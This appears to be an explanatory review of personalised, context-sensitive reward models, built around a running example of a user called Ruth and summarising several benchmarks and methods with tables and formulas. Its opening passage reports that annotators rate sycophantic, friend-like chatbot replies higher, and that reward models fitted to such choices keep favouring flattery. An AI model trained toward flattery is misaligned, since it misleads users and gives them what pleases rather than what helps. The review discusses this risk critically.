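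People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these traits, even after an adjustment for length. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each additional point of friend-like behaviour with a rating 1.11 points higher. By a rough calculation, these two traits could account for about 1.8 of the 7 points by which the trained chatbots outscored the other two. Greater specificity could account for another 2.2 points.

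Kirk and colleagues cite research linking sycophancy to less helpful behaviour towards other people, and friend-like chatbots to emotional attachment. Their own experiment didn't follow participants long enough to measure such effects. If Ruth enjoys a flattering answer about her career plans today but a month later would have preferred frank criticism, a reward model that uses a profile fitted to today's choices will keep favouring flattery. Repeating the comparison an hour later might not reveal the problem, because she could still be enjoying the compliment.

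## Do reward models change their ranking when the context changes?

Reward models often change their ranking when the context changes, but they also miss many changes that should reverse it. A direct test gives a reward model the same responses in two contexts and checks whether its top-ranked response changes. The prompt or a description of the user may state the context, or the model may have to infer it from the user's past choices. Where the tests below have a right answer, a language model or a fixed rule supplied it. The scores therefore measure whether a model can follow a change of context, not how well it predicts real annotators' choices.

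### A change in score without a change in ranking

Harry and colleagues, who reported large differences between one person's Reddit posts, also tested how a user's state affects reward models' scores. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each of 127 questions, such as whether to tell a friend that a new haircut looks bad. Three reward models then scored each answer seven times, once with no information about the user and once with each of six psychological profiles placed before the question. The "distressed" profile describes an anxious person who wants reassurance, and the "driven" profile describes someone focused on achievement.

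The table gives the average change in score compared with no profile, divided by the spread of the scores (Cohen's d).

| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 |

Only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt matter in training, and here the profile is part of the prompt. A profile that lowered the score of every possible answer by 2 would leave the resulting chatbot unchanged. These scores therefore don't support Harry and colleagues' conclusion that a chatbot trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise distressed users, while one trained with Skywork would learn the opposite. To find out whether the ranking changed, they would have needed to score at least two answers to each question, such as a reassuring one and a blunt one.

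The reward models may also have reacted mainly to the presence of a profile. For DeBERTa-RM and Skywork, two very different states lowered the scores by almost the same amount. Only ArmoRM clearly distinguished between them.

Harry and colleagues argue that a reward model should give an answer the same score whatever state the user is in, but this is the wrong standard for a contextual preference. If Ruth wants reassurance before a doctor's appointment and bare facts afterwards, a reward model that gives each answer the same score both times can't be used to train a chatbot to adapt. The context is explicit in the test, and Harry and colleagues intended the six profiles as states that one person might pass through. But each profile also lists personality traits, so the profiles could just as well describe six different people.

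### When the prompt describes the situation

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test rankings directly by changing the prompt so that each of four answers is the best one in turn. They started with 1,097 ordinary prompts, including a request to define armed robbery. For each prompt, language models wrote four good answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be "the only logical fit". In the armed robbery example, one user is preparing documents for a criminal case and should get the terse, formal definition, while another is planning a safety workshop for teenagers and should get a long, casual explanation. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so there are twelve prompts for every four answers.

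A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers the same way every time, so it would pick the right answer out of two exactly half the time and out of four exactly a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 models and scoring methods.

| Model and method | Right answer of two | Right answer of four | Same full ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters), trained as a reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
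| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four answers at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, scores each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The best models clearly take account of the context, but their accuracy gives only a range for how often they reverse their ranking when they should. Each pair of answers is tested with two prompts, and a different answer is right for each prompt. At 70 per cent accuracy, the share of pairs that a model reverses correctly must exceed the share that it reverses in the wrong direction by 40 percentage points. The model therefore reverses between 40 and 70 per cent of pairs correctly. If it seldom reverses in the wrong direction, the true figure is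 close to 40 per cent.

Zhou and Li show where errors are most common, though they don't count types of error. Skywork picked the right answer out of four for 56 per cent of chat prompts but only 42 per cent of reasoning prompts. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and code leave less room for differences in style. General-purpose language models acting as judges did worst on writing prompts, perhaps because those responses are the longest.

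Scoring each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10 also produces ties, which count as errors and may explain why one small model scored only 30 per cent on pairs. The judging instructions asked about relevance, accuracy and usefulness, but didn't mention tone or length. When a language model ranked all four answers together, rewording the prompt usually changed the ranking. But the method also shuffled the answers, so some of these changes may come from their order. The consistency measure is also strict, because a model fails even if it swaps only its third and fourth choices.

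A language model trained with direct preference optimisation can also serve as a reward model, because a response can be scored by how much training changed the probability the model gives it. One such model from the Tulu 3 family scored 55.4 per cent on pairs, compared with 62.7 per cent for an ordinary Tulu 3 reward model. Models trained this way may therefore be worse at following the context, although this is only one comparison.

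Some of the right answers are debatable. The workshop prompt asks for the possible consequences of armed robbery, but the casual answer that should win doesn't cover them, while one of the formal answers mentions long prison sentences. The researchers used language models to check that each prompt suited its intended answer, and inspected a fifth of the sets by hand, but they don't report how often people would choose the intended answer. So we can't tell how far 49 per cent is from the best possible score.

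The prompts state each situation but don't identify a user. The lawyer and the workshop organiser could be two people or Ruth on two days, and a shared reward model could learn the right ranking for both situations. The test also doesn't isolate length, because several other attributes changed at the same time. The tersest answers averaged 528 tokens (words or parts of words) and the most verbose averaged 1,117.

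### Finding the relevant part of a profile

If the prompt doesn't reveal what Ruth wants, a developer could add a written description of her. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models use a description that is mostly irrelevant to the question. It combined 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 simulated users. Each user's values were described in about 200 statements, rewritten from real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Four more statements covered whether the user wanted long or short, easy or difficult, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold responses.

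The reward model took as input the profile, a question such as whether family is important, and two responses by GPT-4o. In four of every six pairs, the responses took different positions, and the correct one matched the user's values. In the other two, both responses took the same position, and the correct one had the user's preferred style.

The best models scored just under 75 per cent with the full profile. A model that ranked half of the pairs correctly and chose at random on the rest would average 75 per cent. A perfect reward model could score 100 per cent, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when it was given just the relevant value and style. Just under 75 per cent would be a good score on real choices, where annotators' mistakes limit even a perfect model.

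The best models scored over 99 per cent when they saw only the relevant preferences. Most of the missing 25 points must therefore come from failing to find or use the relevant statements among the others. Reasoning in words before choosing raised GPT-4.1-Mini's score by 5 or 6 points when the profile included values, but didn't improve the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.1-8B.

The models also gave style more weight than values. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched her style, they chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favored style when the profile had only four statements of each kind, so the length of the values section doesn't explain it. Nothing in these comparisons told the models which kind of preference mattered more, but Ghate and colleagues still treat the value match as the right answer, which a real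 user might dispute.

This test is about differences between people, because each simulated user wants the same style for every question. The profile states the preferences, but the model has to infer which ones matter. It would need the same skill to use a description of Ruth such as "short answers to factual questions, full explanations about health". For the ferritin prompt, it would have to apply only the second half. If it missed that half, it might use its own default preferences. Without a profile, most of the six models favoured longer responses, although Gemini favoured shorter ones.

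### Do reward models read the preference labels?

Many users never write a description of what they want. A personalised reward model can instead take a few of a user's past comparisons as input when it scores responses to a new prompt. These help only if the model's scores depend on which response the user chose in each comparison.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping the labels. Their reward models read four past comparisons, with the responses marked as chosen or rejected, and then scored two responses to a new prompt. For each case that a model had predicted correctly, the researchers swapped the labels in some of the past comparisons and left the prompts and responses unchanged. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other response to the new prompt. The flip rate is the share of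 these swaps that reversed the model's prediction, averaged over cases:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \frac{\text{swaps that reverse the prediction in case } j}{\text{valid swaps in case } j}$$

Here C is the set of cases that the model first predicted correctly and that have at least one valid swap. The flip rate would be 100 per cent for a model that always followed the labels and 0 for one that used only the surrounding text.

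Suppose Ruth chose the short answer in all four comparisons, and Anders chose the long answer in the same four. Their histories differ only in the labels. A reward model with a flip rate near zero would usually make the same prediction for both.

The table shows the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The UF-P-2 dataset has two simulated users, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest response. UF-P-4 adds a user who values following instructions and another who values truthfulness.

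| Measure | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 6.83% | 20.82% |
| Flip rate with an added instruction to attend to the labels | 8.98% | 8.17% |
| Accuracy on new prompts | 53.33% | 60.46% |
| Accuracy with the added instruction | 53.97% | 58.80% |

Across three datasets and two models, the average flip rate was 14.05 per cent, so the models kept their original prediction about 86 per cent of the time even though the labels now pointed to the other response. Telling Qwen to pay attention to the labels made little difference on UF-P-2 and reduced the flip rate on UF-P-4.

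The models did make some use of the past comparisons. Including them raised Qwen's accuracy on its UF-P-2 training data from 48 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy on new prompts was only 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. The past comparisons may help a model recognise each training example and recall the answer. High training accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a personalised reward model has learned anyone's preferences.

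These models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may use the labels better. Wang and colleagues' proposed training method raised the average flip rate to 77.81 per cent, so small models can learn to use the labels.

The simulated users differ from one another, but each user's taste stays the same across prompts, and the reward model has to infer it from the labels. A similar test could measure whether a model tracks how one person's preferences change with the prompt. If Ruth's history covered code and health, a researcher could swap only the labels on code. The model's predictions about code should then reverse, while its predictions about health should stay the same. A model that infers one general taste from her history would fail this test.

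### Inferring a preference from earlier conversations

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Ruth's case, because many of its simulated users want opposite things in different situations. The paper tests language models that answer users, not reward models, but a reward model would need to make the same inferences to follow a person's preferences as they change with context.

Each preference depends on a "context factor", such as a person, place, object or activity. In one example, a researcher wants help writing a paper. She wants to focus on classical methods if her co-author is Dr Chen, because she and Dr Chen have disagreed before, but to embrace computational methods if it is Dr Park, who favours them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated most of the material, including the users' preferences. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed these preferences, and the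 researchers corrected about 9 per cent of the cases.

In each of 756 cases, the model reads eight earlier conversations and a new request that mentions the context factor but not the preference. The model has to find the earlier conversations that involve the same factor and use the user's feedback on the chatbot's replies to work out what she wanted. She only hints at her preference in this feedback, for example by pointing out what is wrong with a reply.

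The cases come in three types. In a consistent case, at least one earlier conversation has the same factor and preference as the new request. A contrastive case also includes a different factor for which the user wants the opposite. In a changing case, the user used to want the opposite for the same factor.

GPT-4o compared the model's description of the preference with the true one, requirement by requirement. Precision is the share of the model's requirements that were right, and recall is the share of the true requirements that it found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

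| Model | Consistent (F1) | Contrastive (F1) | Changing (F1) | Only the relevant conversations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, with a precision of 49.1 per cent and a recall of 64.6 per cent. Adding an opposite preference for another factor lowered the average F1 score across all ten models only slightly, from 42.1 on consistent cases to 39.9 on contrastive ones. Removing the irrelevant conversations raised each model's overall score by about 18 to 30 points. The main difficulty was therefore finding the relevant conversations, even when the user's preferences didn't conflict.

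The errors fit this explanation. The researchers examined 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had inferred the preference from the wrong context in 86 per cent of its 50, and Llama 3.1 405B had done so in 40 per cent. In another 50 per cent, Llama relied on the new request or common sense instead of the earlier conversations.

Models also did better when the relevant conversations came last. This may be why most of them scored highest on changing cases, where the user's current preference appears late in the history. A model that relies on recent conversations would handle a lasting change of taste well but could fail on a contextual preference. It might give Ruth a terse answer about ferritin because her last three questions were about code.

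Models matched a user's preference closely when the prompt stated it. GPT-4o rated DeepSeek-R1's replies 9.66 out of 10 for matching the preference in that case, compared with 7.68 when the model had to infer it.

All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these scores may understate what current models can do. The preferences are also harder to guess than Ruth's wish for a short answer about the cup, which most people probably share. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose preferences that common sense wouldn't reveal, such as which methods to emphasise for which co-author.

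## How can a reward model let one person's preference vary with context?

A reward model can predict how Ruth's preference changes between contexts only if its inputs differ between them. The prompts about the cup and ferritin already differ. For her doctor's appointment, the developer has to add information, such as a written description of the situation, notes about Ruth or her past choices. Researchers have built reward models that use each of these, and several predict choices better than a shared model does. None of the tests checks whether the model can predict the choices of a real person whose preference reverses.

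### Stating the context in words

Pitis and colleagues split the task into two steps. The first identifies the context, such as that Ruth has an appointment the next day. The second scores the responses for that context. If several contexts are possible, the overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{overall score} = \sum_z q_z \times (\text{score in context } z)$$

Here q_z is the model's estimate of how probable context z is, given the prompt.

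Their argument for the split is a bound on the error. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two responses, Δ_z the difference in context z, and p_z the true probability of that context. Hats mark the model's estimates of the differences. Then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - q_z|$$

The first sum is the error in judging the responses within each context. The second is the error in guessing the context, which matters more when the responses differ a lot.

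In an earlier example, the long ferritin answer was worth 2 more to Ruth before an appointment (probability 0.6) and 2 less when she was in a hurry (probability 0.4), so the true average difference was 0.4. Suppose a model estimates the two differences as 1.5 and −1.5 and considers the circumstances equally likely. Its average is 0, so its error is 0.4. The bound on this error is 0.8, made up of 0.5 for judging the differences and 0.3 for guessing the probabilities.

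If a model judges well in any context it is given, the remaining problem is to find the context. The bound doesn't prove that splitting the task into guessing the context and judging the responses reduces the error, because a more detailed context is harder to guess, even though it makes judging easier. In the extreme case, the context could state which response the person prefers, which would make judging trivial but guessing the context as hard as the original problem.

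To train and test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses, along with two contexts for each pair, so that each response is better in one context. A context is either a one-sentence criterion or a short scenario. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, a response about nutrition and history suits a student in a nutrition class, while a response about sales suits a student in a business competition. A model that ignores the context can only score about 50 per cent. People who checked 100 samples of each kind agreed with 97 per cent of the labels for criteria and 95 per cent for scenarios.

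The researchers then trained an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from this data and UltraFeedback. They also tested it on 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4 to guess a context for each vote from the prompt and the two responses.

| Model | Criterion given | Scenario given | Real votes, no context | Real votes, guessed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
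| Original 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Same model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 72.0% | 77.1% |

Training on reversals almost solved the synthetic test but made no clear difference on the real votes. When GPT-4 was also given the voter's choice before writing the context, the trained model's accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. We can't treat that figure as attainable, because that context may have revealed the choice. Still, these results suggest that guessing the context is now harder than judging responses once the context is known.

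The trained model also sometimes ignored the context. When the context was a request for bad responses, the model still chose the voter's preferred response in 51.8 per cent of the Arena pairs, when it should have done so in far fewer than half.

### Weighting several reward functions

Writing a context for every training example is expensive. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, reduce the cost by first learning several reward functions from ordinary comparisons. A small network, the router, reads the prompt and sets the weight of each function:

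$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big)$$

Here r_k is the k-th reward function and f_k(x) is its weight, and the weights for each prompt add up to 1. Training raises the probability of the recorded choices, with a penalty that discourages the router from relying on one function. The researchers keep an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model unchanged and train only the router and one extra layer per function, which took up to four hours on four GPUs.

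Suppose one function always scores the short answer 3 higher and another always scores the long answer 3 higher. If the router gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the cup prompt, the predicted probability of the short answer is 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.047, or 86 per cent. If it reverses the weights for the ferritin prompt, the probability is 14 per cent.

These predictions fit Ruth, but the model would make the same ones for Anders, because the router's only input is the prompt. At this stage the annotators still share one model, but it can keep opposite tastes in separate functions instead of averaging them into one score.

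In the second stage, Shen and colleagues add a written context to the prompt, such as a request for easy instructions. For each example with a context, they reweight the functions by how well they predicted the choice:

$$\text{new weight}_k \;\propto\; \text{old weight}_k \times p_k^{1/\tau}$$

Here p_k is the probability that function k gave to the recorded choice. The researchers then train the router to produce the new weights from the prompt and context, so it can set weights for prompts that have no recorded choices yet.

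The constant τ controls how far one choice moves the weights. If two functions start with equal weights and assign the choice probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, a τ of 1 makes those the new weights. Shen and colleagues used 0.001 or less, which gives nearly all the weight to the better function even if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.50. The router therefore learns as strongly from a careless choice, which favors the wrong function, as from a careful one, and only other examples with similar contexts can correct the mistake.

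| Method | Pitis and colleagues' reversal data | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| Several functions, same weights for every prompt | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Several functions, router with written context | 82.2% | 78.3% |

HelpSteer2 is a dataset of human ratings on five qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity. The router needed only 50 examples with contexts for each quality. But it did worse than the single function on two of the nine qualities in the reversal data, by 5 percentage points on creativity and 8.5 on storytelling. Tripling the number of examples narrowed both gaps but didn't close them.

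The functions themselves were better than these results suggest. If we pick the best function for each quality in the reversal data, the average accuracy is 92.1 per cent. That figure is somewhat optimistic because we use the test results to pick the functions, but it again suggests that choosing the context is the harder step. HelpSteer2 also can't show whether the router would switch Ruth from long to short answers, because its only context about length is a request for a detailed response.

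### Writing new criteria for each prompt

P-GenRM, the model by Zhang and colleagues whose two descriptions of one user appeared earlier, doesn't use a fixed set of reward functions. For each prompt, it writes a new description and weighted criteria from three of the person's past choices, then scores the two responses. Training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI's o3 writes example evaluations using past choices and any preferences the person has stated. P-GenRM learns to imitate the evaluations that pass a filter.
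2. **Reinforcement learning.** P-GenRM now sees only past choices. It earns 1 point for scoring the chosen response higher, and up to 0.5 more if a language model judges that its criteria cover the person's stated preferences.
3. **Harder examples.** The share of difficult comparisons rises gradually, and only the correct choice earns a reward.

The second stage of training uses the stated preferences as the correct answers, so people don't need to state any when the finished model scores responses for them.

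| 8-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| After imitation | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| After harder examples | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Shared reward model, for comparison | 67.2% | 63.3% |

P-GenRM beats the shared model on both datasets, which record choices by real users. But P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning, while the shared model only outputs a score, so some of the gain may come from the reasoning rather than the personal information.

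A more direct test compared writing a new description for each prompt with SynthesizeMe, which writes one description per person and reuses it. Neither method had extra training in this test.

| Language model | Description | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One per person | 62.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | New for each prompt | 64.2% | 58.0% |
| o3 | One per person | 67.7% | 58.5% |
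| o3 | New for each prompt | 69.1% | 63.9% |

New descriptions did better every time, though the differences on Chatbot Arena are no larger than their standard errors. The biggest gain, 5.4 points for o3 on PRISM, is unlikely to be chance, but it may come from the instructions, which also differ between the two methods. The published instructions for new descriptions have places for the person's stated style and their ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, both of which PRISM records. A cleaner test would use the description written for one of Ruth's prompts on another. If accuracy fell, the description must have contained something specific to the first prompt.

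Selecting past choices at random is also a weakness for someone like Ruth. If a quarter of her past prompts are about health, there is a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) that none of the three selected choices will be about health. P-GenRM would then have to infer her taste in health answers from her choices about code and unit conversions. Selecting choices from the most similar past prompts would be an easy improvement.

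The written analysis takes time. The Chatbot Arena test took 14 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues concede that a model that outputs only a number may be faster. Scoring would take much longer in reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to judge a very large number of responses.

### Using notes about the user

A reward model can also take a chatbot's notes about its user as input. Knowing more about a person doesn't always lead to an answer they like better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared answers written using notes about them with answers written without the notes.

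| Instruction to the chatbot | Preferred the answer with notes | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use notes only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use notes where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use notes as much as possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with notes scheduled the work for noon because a note said the person was most productive then. The participant much preferred the answer without notes. Preferences also depended on the language model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with notes by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without notes by 59.5 to 30.7 per cent. These percentages pool all participants, so they don't show whether anyone wanted notes for one kind of question and not for another.

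The researchers then built a reward model to predict the choices. A language model looked at labelled examples and proposed reasons for people's preferences, which a second step merged into a short list. In one run this produced 12 features, three of them about the notes. A logistic regression then gave each feature a weight, the same for every user:

$$P(\text{prefers the answer with notes}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j x_j\Big)$$

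One feature is how relevant the notes are to the question. In an ordinary reward model, this would cancel out, like any feature that both responses share. But here the model predicts a choice between an answer with notes and one without, so relevant notes can favour the first. Ruth's preference for personal answers could then change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

The reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of 291 clear choices by people who were not in its training data. Without the three features about notes, its accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent, so they seem to help. GPT-5.2, asked directly which answer the person would prefer, was right 58.1 per cent of the time, or 59.6 per cent with a list of criteria. (The paper's introduction gives 59.6 per cent as the result without the criteria, but its results table gives that figure as the result with them.)

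GPT-5.2 is a weak baseline, however. Based on the published figures, we could get 64.3 per cent right by knowing only which language model wrote the two answers and always picking the type of answer that people usually preferred from that model. This rule relies on hindsight, but its accuracy suggests that much of the reward model's lead could come from recognising differences between language models.

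The model's second-largest weight is on length, and it adds more to the longer answer's score on every prompt. To learn that Ruth wants a short answer about the cup and a long one about ferritin, the model would need a new feature that combines length with the kind of prompt.

### Updating a few weights from past choices

Wang and colleagues found that small reward models often ignored which response a user had chosen when they read past comparisons as text. Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training, uses each comparison to change some of the reward model's own weights. In every sixth layer, a matrix W processes a list of numbers k that summarises the prompt and response. For each past comparison, the method computes k⁺ for the chosen response and k⁻ for the rejected one, and updates the matrix:

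$$W \;\leftarrow\; W + \eta\, v\,(k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top}$$

Here η is the step size, and v is a direction associated with higher scores. The formula gives the update directly, without the usual repeated training steps. The model then scores new responses for this user with the updated matrix.

In a simplified version of the model, the updates change the score difference between two new responses A and B by

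$$c \sum_i (k_i^{+} - k_i^{-}) \cdot (k_A - k_B)$$

where c is a positive constant. A past comparison favours A if A differs from B in the same way as the chosen response differed from the rejected one. Because k includes the prompt, comparisons on similar prompts can count for more.

Suppose Ruth's history contains one health question, for which she chose the long answer, and three unit conversions, for which she chose the short one. For a new health question, about ferritin, the earlier health comparison adds 0.9 in favour of the long answer. If k separates the topics well, each conversion might subtract only 0.2, which leaves 0.3 in favour of the long answer. If k mostly records length, each conversion might subtract 0.5, which leaves 0.6 in favour of the short answer.

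The developer first has to train the whole reward model to use these updates. Wang and colleagues did this with simulated users and four past comparisons for each prediction. The table shows the accuracy of their 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Two simulated users | Four simulated users | 120 simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past comparisons as text | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
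| Best competing method | 69.6% | 60.5% | 58.2% |
| Updated weights | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The method was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the comparisons as text, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the model separately for each prediction. The results are good evidence that the method can learn a stable taste from four comparisons. But they don't show that it can learn a taste that changes with the prompt, because the simulated users' tastes never did.

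### What Ruth's four choices would require

Ruth chose the short answer about the cup, the long one about ferritin, the travel response that began with questions, and the immediate fix for the code error. Each approach would need something different to learn all four preferences.

| Approach | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Context stated in words | A line with each prompt, such as "needs only the number" or "wants to understand a test result" |
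| Several reward functions | Functions that favour short answers, long answers, questions and immediate answers, and a router that picks the right one for each prompt |
| New criteria for each prompt | Relevant past choices among the three that the model reads |
| Notes and shared weights | Features that combine length or questions with the kind of prompt |
| Updated weights | Past comparisons of each kind, and internal summaries that separate the kinds of prompt |

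A developer should also run the same test on Anders, because even a shared model might get Ruth's choices right. If Anders wants the opposite on all four, the router would need his identity or a written context, and the model with notes would need notes that distinguish him from Ruth. The other two methods could use his past choices.

### Finer contexts leave less data

Judging becomes easier as the context becomes more specific. The trained model of Pitis and colleagues scored 98.5 per cent with a criterion for each pair, 96.2 per cent with a scenario, and 80.3 per cent with one description of a user for all prompts. (The labels for the last test came from GPT-4 playing five invented users, so the comparison is rough.)

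But the more contexts we use, the fewer of Ruth's choices fall in each. Suppose she has made 60 comparisons between short and long answers. In a single context, the standard error of her rate of choosing the long answer is at most 6.5 percentage points. If we divide the comparisons equally among four contexts, it is at most 13 points in each. With 20 contexts it is at most 29 points, which is too large for the estimates to be useful.

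The estimate for each context therefore has to borrow from other data. A simple way is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+m}\,(\text{her rate in this context}) + \frac{m}{n+m}\,(\text{borrowed rate})$$

Here n is the number of comparisons the annotator has made in the context. The constant m should be larger the more alike people are. For example, if people choose the long answer to explanatory prompts 80 per cent of the time on average, and individual rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, m should be about 5.

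Suppose Ruth has judged three explanatory prompts and chosen the long answer every time. To estimate how often she prefers long answers to such prompts, we can combine her rate of 100 per cent, weighted 3/8, with other people's rate of 80 per cent, weighted 5/8. The result is about 88 per cent. If she had chosen the long answer in 27 of 30 comparisons, the estimate would be about 89 per cent and would depend mostly on her own choices.

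The developer could instead base the estimate partly on Ruth's choices in other contexts. If she chooses the long answer to factual prompts only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate after three explanatory prompts would be (3/8) × 100 + (5/8) × 10, or 44 per cent. The model would predict that she prefers the short answer, although she chose the long one all three times. This method works when a person's taste is stable across contexts, but not when it reverses.

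Borrowing from other people can fail too. A colleague who always wants short answers might choose the short answer to his first two explanatory prompts. With the same m, the model would still estimate his chance of choosing the long answer at 57 per cent. The error is smaller if the model borrows only from people whose other choices resemble his.

P-GenRM can borrow in this way. It groups users by their written descriptions and combines a person's own scores with scores based on the preferences of similar users. On Chatbot Arena, averaging 16 analyses of the person with analyses of eight similar users raised accuracy from 72.7 to 75.9 per cent. With 16 similar users instead of eight, accuracy fell to 72.6 per cent, perhaps because the additional users were less similar. With eight similar users and no analysis of the person, it was 66.9 per cent.

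Shen and colleagues faced the same trade-off in choosing the number of reward functions. Too few couldn't represent all the tastes in the data, but adding more meant the router needed more examples with contexts to learn when to use each one. They suggest merging functions that make nearly the same predictions.

### When is it better to ask?

When the data contains no evidence of the relevant circumstance, asking the person about it is better than inferring it. A model can't tell from Ruth's past choices whether she has an appointment tomorrow, but she could say so in one sentence.

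A description of the person also helps a reward model when the person is new. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer descriptions of the five invented users from their past choices and gave these to their trained reward model. Accuracy was 52.8 per cent with no description, 63.7 per cent with one inferred from two choices, 69.6 per cent from eight and 76.2 per cent from 32. The true description did better than any of these, at 80.3 per cent.

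Real people's statements are less informative than the invented users' true descriptions, which lacked nothing important because GPT-4 had used them to make those users' choices. In PRISM, participants described in their own words how a chatbot should behave, but when Zhang and colleagues gave these statements to o3, its accuracy on a sample of the data rose only from 62.4 to 64.2 per cent. A general statement such as "be respectful and truthful" seldom indicates which of two answers to a particular question a person will prefer. Asking Ruth what she needs this answer for is probably more useful than asking what kind of answers she likes.

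Annotation projects should ask annotators about the purpose before showing them the responses. An annotator who has already chosen may describe a purpose that fits her choice, and the recorded context would then reveal that choice, as GPT-4's descriptions may have done. Pitis and colleagues suggest it may make sense to spend some of the annotation budget on recording contexts instead of ranking responses to ambiguous prompts.

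A chatbot also has to consider whether a question is worth the interruption. Suppose the long answer is worth 2 more than the short one to Ruth with probability p, and 2 less otherwise, and that p is at least one half. Without asking, the chatbot should give the long answer and will be wrong with probability 1 − p. A question that reveals her circumstances is then worth 2(1 − p) on average, which is 0.8 if p is 0.6 and 0.1 if p is 0.95. If answering the question inconveniences her by the equivalent of 0.3, the chatbot should ask in the first case but not in the second.

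A reward model's confidence can help identify the uncertain cases. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was right on 83.7 per cent of the half of the comparisons where it was most confident, and on about 62 per cent of the other half. Asking the user a question would be most useful in that less confident half, as long as the choice matters to them. It makes sense to ask about Ruth's travel plan, because the right plan depends on her budget, which the chatbot can't infer. For her code error, one fix may work for nearly every version of the software, in which case a question would only delay it.
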